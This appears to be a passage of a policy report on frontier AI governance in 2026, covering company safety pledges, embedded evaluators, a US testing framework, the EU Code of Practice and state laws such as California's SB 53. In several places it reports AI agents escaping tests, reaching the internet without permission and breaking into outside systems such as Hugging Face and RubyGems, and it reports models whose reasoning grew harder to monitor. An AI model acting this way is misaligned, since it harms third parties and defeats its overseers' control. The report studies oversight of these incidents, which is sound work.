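In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said in November that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A reader of the weakened pledges would not have expected these substantial changes.

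The pauses support only limited conclusions, though. The September pause followed an incident, whereas the original pledges were meant to stop a company before anything went wrong. OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended. Eleven days is also too short to show whether it would accept falling months behind a rival.

### What public documents miss

In late May 2026, as described earlier, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The Index stopped collecting evidence a few days later, and its reviewers, who couldn't have known about the incident, gave OpenAI the top score for risk assessment. They praised the range of its tests and its work with outside testers. They also noticed a gap in its policy that was relevant to the incident, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely instead of afterwards.

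Brundage and colleagues describe other common gaps in public documents. A company may publish a test result without the exact test conditions, and readers may be unable to tell whether the result applies more generally. They also can't see whether the company has softened or withheld bad findings. Even when outsiders get private access, the developer can often influence when they test, what they look at and what they publish.

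Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025. In a study like the one by Wang and colleagues, less disclosure would be indistinguishable from worse behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

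Two developers have recently given evaluators much more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

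An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff can see which tests the company skipped, who objected and whether managers listened. None of that would appear in a framework or a model's published documentation. Redactions in the evaluator's report matter less if they cover only trade secrets and security details, but readers can't check this without seeing the redacted text. One easy remedy would be to let evaluators state publicly whether a redaction had weakened their conclusions.

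Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. METR's access is similar, but it has less power, because a bank examiner works for a government that can restrict the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's position is closer to that of INPO's inspectors at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, who criticised the plant for more than two years before the regulator shut it.

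### The federal testing framework

The US government has set up its own voluntary scheme under an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government review before a model's release. The Next Web reports that the review window is 30 days.

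By early August officials had finished the framework, and on 4 August they discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House hadn't announced any agreements. Both accounts may be accurate. Wang and colleagues turned the promises of 2023 into 30 questions, but outsiders can't do that here because the public has no text of whatever the companies accepted.

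From what is known, the scheme's scope seems narrow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the government is focusing on cybersecurity and national security instead of AI safety in general. The benchmarks and the threshold that determines which models count are classified, although officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The review also takes place before a release, so it might never have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI never intended to release.

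Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, since they could also show foreign governments what American officials fear most. But the framework itself isn't classified, so protecting the benchmarks doesn't justify withholding all of it. Much of the burden falls on small developers, who may not know whether their next model is covered or which "trusted partners" will get early access to other companies' models.

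On paper, a company could refuse the review, because Trump's order doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

In practice, companies have had reasons to comply. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

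No company is publicly known to have refused, so any penalty for refusing is untested. The scheme seems to fall between a voluntary code and a licence. That may make it more effective than the promises of 2023, but the pressure comes from officials' discretion, which companies can't predict and courts would find hard to review.

**Hiring auditors by New Year.** On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a separate accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

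The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published some, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

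These are some of the practices the experts endorsed in 2023. Dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But the companies choose their own auditors, and four weeks is little time to find a good one. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, as well as a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such measures, the audits could, like those of Responsible Care, produce certificates but no measurable improvement.

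### From practice to law

One reading of this record is that voluntary promises only weakly constrain companies, because companies can rewrite them. The best evidence is the pause pledges, which were the part of the frameworks most likely to make a company lose its lead. Four leading developers weakened or dropped them before any regulator could rely on them.

The other reading is that the promises created practices that laws could adopt. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described a path in which companies try different practices, the better ones become common, standards bodies write them down and legislators make them compulsory. Part of this has happened, since several laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

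Congress may go further and make evaluations of advanced models compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would do this and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to check the developers. Such bills would have been much harder to write in 2023, when few people outside the companies had tested a frontier model.

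The promises may not have led to the bills. The incidents of 2026 frightened legislators, who might have demanded evaluations even if no company had volunteered for one. None of the three bills has passed, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of that act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

The second reading fits the record on testing, publishing and admitting evaluators, which companies have kept doing and in some cases expanded. It fits poorly on pausing. Companies have no settled practice of pausing at a threshold, so legislators would have to write that rule themselves. The SAFE AI Act attempts this by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models may improve, a limit no company has ever promised.

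## Codes with a law behind them: the first enforcement

Laws in the EU and three American states now back some of the safety promises that AI developers make. The EU had outside experts write one code for the whole industry, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California, New York and Illinois instead require each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Officials have barely begun to use their powers under either approach, so there are no court rulings yet. Most of the evidence comes from the texts and from the first requests and complaints.

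### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code provides it. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, campaigners and national officials. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Even so, public drafting took only eight months, compared with 41 months for the first harmonised standard, partly because no national standards bodies had to vote.

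Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access to the people writing their rules.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form on which any developer of a general-purpose model can document it, and the Copyright chapter covers compliance with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. It takes a developer through these steps:

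1. **Write a framework.** The company sets out how it will assess and limit risks, and which levels of risk it will accept. It gives this document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every company must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
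3. **Analyse them.** The company works out how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares its results with measurable criteria that it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and goes through the process again.
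5. **Report to the AI Office.** A model report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.
6. **Keep watching.** The company monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Under the Code's fourth step, a company must decide before seeing its test results how much risk it will tolerate, but it chooses the level itself.

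### Who answers for risk inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code addresses the risk that nobody in a large organisation feels responsible for acting on test results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must define four responsibilities, assign them to people and describe the arrangement in its framework. The Code suggests who might hold each one.

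| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising the whole process | A board committee or an independent council |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
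| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the process works | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The division between the second and third rows matters most. A head of research knows the model best but also wants to finish it, so the Code suggests a second executive who isn't responsible for releasing products. In 2023, researchers found no public evidence that the companies trying to build AGI had a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. An official can now ask a signatory to say who holds each responsibility.

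The people who hold these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is on the list because safety tests need the same chips as training runs. A regulator could check all of this from budgets and records. The last part of Commitment 8, which requires a "healthy risk culture", would be much harder to check, although employees can at least say whether their managers punish people who raise concerns.

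The Hugging Face incident illustrates how officials could use Commitment 8. An investigator could ask who was responsible for the risk when OpenAI staff let the tests resume on 5 July, whether that person had heard about the agents seen in May, and who had the authority to keep the tests stopped. Even a company that had filled every post might answer these questions poorly.

The Commission published its report on Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code and nearly three months after enforcement began. The report focuses on how responsibilities are allocated because that most needs clarifying. Signatories had therefore been following one of the Code's more concrete commitments without an agreed interpretation of it.

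### What signing does in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to every developer the Act covers, whether or not it signs. Until a harmonised standard is available, the Act lets a company rely on an approved code to show that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose.

A harmonised standard has a stronger effect than the Code, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to overcome that presumption. The Act gives this effect only to standards, although Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, and many other commentators describe the Code as creating a presumption of compliance too. No harmonised standards exist yet for general-purpose models, so no frontier developer can have the presumption.

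A signatory that breaks the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, because the Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act. But the Code is the Commission's approved way of meeting the Act's duties, so a signatory that departed from it would need to explain how else it was meeting them.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported. Its web page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission doesn't explain the lower number there, but notes that some signatories may not appear immediately.

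xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign at all, saying that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek weren't on the 2025 list either.

A company that refuses to sign faces three disadvantages. It has to find its own adequate way to meet each duty and persuade the Commission that it works, without the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It can also expect more questions, since officials know less about its methods. Finally, the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny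 and smaller fines.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that they had a choice, but the promise of smaller fines put pressure on them, as the Commission presumably intended. This may have worked better than a purely voluntary scheme would have. All the leading American developers except Meta accepted at least the safety chapter.

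Companies that signed the Code have still come under scrutiny, however. The two developers under the most scrutiny in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed all of it.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Commission's supervision during that year as very cooperative. His firm represents AI developers, so he saw it from their side.

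Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined solely for refusing a request for information.

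The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Losing the European market for several months could easily cost a large developer more than the fine, just as the shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant cost its operator more than the fine it received.

Days before these powers took effect, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The American nuclear industry sent about 20 of its own inspectors to a single plant, so a unit of 36 couldn't run two inspections of that size at once. The Commission was recruiting more staff for the AI Office that summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

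The Office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It also announces confidential channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable for overseeing internal research, which customers never see. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant, for example, closed after six outside engineers told the regulator what they had seen.

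### The first requests for information

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

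The questions covered how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission separately pressed companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. This was simpler because anyone can see whether a summary exists.

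By then, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had reported that Claude models got into the systems of three companies. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both developers had told them about these incidents before going public.

OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another incident, in which its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI hadn't filed one, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. It's unclear whether OpenAI broke the law, because the Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and doesn't make clear how serious they have to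 be.

The Code could fill this gap. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is more precise than the Act's "without undue delay", but both rules apply only to "serious" incidents, and the company is the first to judge which incidents qualify. A rule requiring a report whenever a model reached an outside system without permission would be easier to apply, although a unit of 36 people would have to read some trivial reports.

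### From questions towards a formal case

The Commission's language became sharper in September. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said recalling models was an option in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over particular incidents.

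The Commission then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

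By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, nearly five months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had announced no fine, restriction or formal case under these rules.

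The delay shows that the AI Office can't yet keep pace with the events it supervises. OpenAI had paused its own training twice before the October questions were reported. Competition and privacy cases in the EU often take years too, so the delay doesn't show that the law is weak.

Any formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the exemption as an open question for models that escape from tests. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation and that nobody has settled how its powers apply to an unreleased model. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during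 internal research. The best feature of that theory is probably its focus on what the company did, but the company must still have owed the duty for the model in question.

The strongest remedy, a recall by the Commission, fits these incidents poorly because OpenAI never planned to sell the main model that attacked Hugging Face. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also points out that a company can say it has shut down one model and then use a different one. He suggests that officials check whether companies are following the Code and specify how they must prevent a repeat, such as by cutting off internet access until they have fixed a problem.

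### Marking companies by their own criteria

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office judges companies largely by criteria the companies set themselves. The Code specifies where developers must explain themselves, but leaves them much freedom to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. She worries most about value judgements that look like technical methods.

One of her examples is OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice because it makes the model look more dangerous. A company could instead count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer, and readers would notice only if they studied the method.

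Her second example is harder to defend. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, released the model anyway and said it wouldn't accept any further loss of its ability to monitor that reasoning. More testing can't settle how much loss is too much, so someone has to decide, and for now OpenAI does.

The usual reply is that a regulator couldn't write better criteria, because fixed standards would soon be out of date and the companies know the most about their models. Martino Lena accepts the first reason, so she proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that every developer explain its choice at each one. Officials could then see which company was the outlier without first deciding what the right answer was.

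This would be useful and take fairly little effort, but comparing companies works only if they differ, and competition may push all of them to accept the same risk. The list also wouldn't reveal false answers. In an open letter to EU leaders, Stuart Russell and several campaign groups asked for the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute and test results. The reply to the critics will be more convincing once the AI Office has used its legal power to run its own tests.

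### California makes each company's text enforceable

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal use.

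The framework must also cover the company's use of standards and best practices, but the law doesn't name or require any particular standard. A developer could probably meet this requirement with a paragraph describing ISO/IEC 42001 and some Frontier Model Forum reports.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

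Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As an earlier section explained, the definition of such an incident may not cover the Hugging Face breach. Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks is broader, because a company can break its own rules without hurting anyone. California could ask whether OpenAI followed its framework when it let the tests resume, even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach that followed.

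The first complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, which had checked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI answered that it needed them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No resulting penalty is publicly known.

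The dispute shows a problem with enforcing rules that a company wrote itself. If a rule is ambiguous, the company can clarify it in its own favour after being accused of breaking it. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might do the same here, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

A company can also keep its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its older safety policy as separate and voluntary. This can be legitimate, because a legal text has to be exact and a research policy may need to be ambitious. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may not be enforceable. Anthropic's promise to pause training, which it weakened in early 2026, was in its voluntary policy.

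### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $1 million to $3 million. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, where large developers must file their disclosure statements. A permanent office should build up more expertise than an attorney general who also handles every other kind of case.

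Illinois goes beyond both by making a current disclosure statement a condition of developing a frontier model. This is the closest any of the three comes to a licence, although officials don't have to approve the model. It is also the easiest duty to enforce, because the state would have to prove only that the company was covered and had no valid statement on file, not that its safety tests were inadequate.

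None of these penalties would matter much financially to a frontier developer. In the earlier example of two competing developers, only a penalty above $400 million would deter a company with a 10% chance of being caught. The EU's maximum could exceed that threshold for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, while the largest single penalty in New York would be less than a hundredth of it. State prosecutors can seek penalties for several violations, but a public finding would probably matter more than the fine, because it would embarrass the company and help anyone suing it for damages.

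### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal law can let states add stricter duties or prevent them from doing so. Most of the argument in Washington is about whether to prevent them. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

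In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while keeping general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. If Congress agreed, SB 53's duties could disappear with little to replace them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning the main state laws into federal law instead. SB 53's duties would then apply nationwide, and only Congress could strengthen them.

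Three similar laws with different reporting deadlines create work without making anyone safer, and a single national rule would avoid this. But a national rule would be slower to revise. New York rewrote its Act within months, while Congress has yet to pass any frontier AI law. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. Their win may make it harder to pass a federal law that limits state rules without imposing strong federal duties.

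### A shared code or each company's own text

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed text | Outside experts, with each company filling in its own criteria | The company |
| Can a company weaken it alone? | Only the parts it wrote | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| What the public can read | Summaries, and only in some cases | The whole framework, apart from redactions |
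| Who can inspect a model | The AI Office | Nobody under SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's design is easier to evade than the EU's. Developers are less exposed to prosecution if they write vague frameworks than if they make exact promises, so the law mildly discourages the detail it needs to be effective. In the EU, a signatory can set its risk levels too high, but it can't drop cyberattacks from the list of risks or decide that it doesn't need a risk owner. A company that refuses to sign still has to satisfy the Act. The main way to avoid the European rules is to keep a model inside the company, where it is disputed how far they apply. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use.

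A developer can revise its own text in an afternoon, whether to respond to a new danger or to remove an inconvenient safeguard. Revising the European Code is much harder because it means going back to the experts, the companies and the member states, and drafting took eight months the first time. Because it is slow to change, the Code is well suited to minimum duties that companies would like to drop, but poorly suited to particular tests.

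Enforcement is harder to compare. The AI Office has far greater powers, but it has to judge whether a company managed its risks adequately, which experts can disagree about. A Californian prosecutor only has to judge whether the company did what it said it would. When the promise is specific, an outsider can often spot a breach, as the Midas Project believed it had, and the state can follow up without its own testing laboratory.

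The EU has less of this outside help because most of the Code's documents go only to the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some secrecy is reasonable for security details, but a unit of 36 people would benefit from more readers. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the same companies to publish their frameworks, which anyone in Brussels can read and compare with what the companies have told the AI Office.
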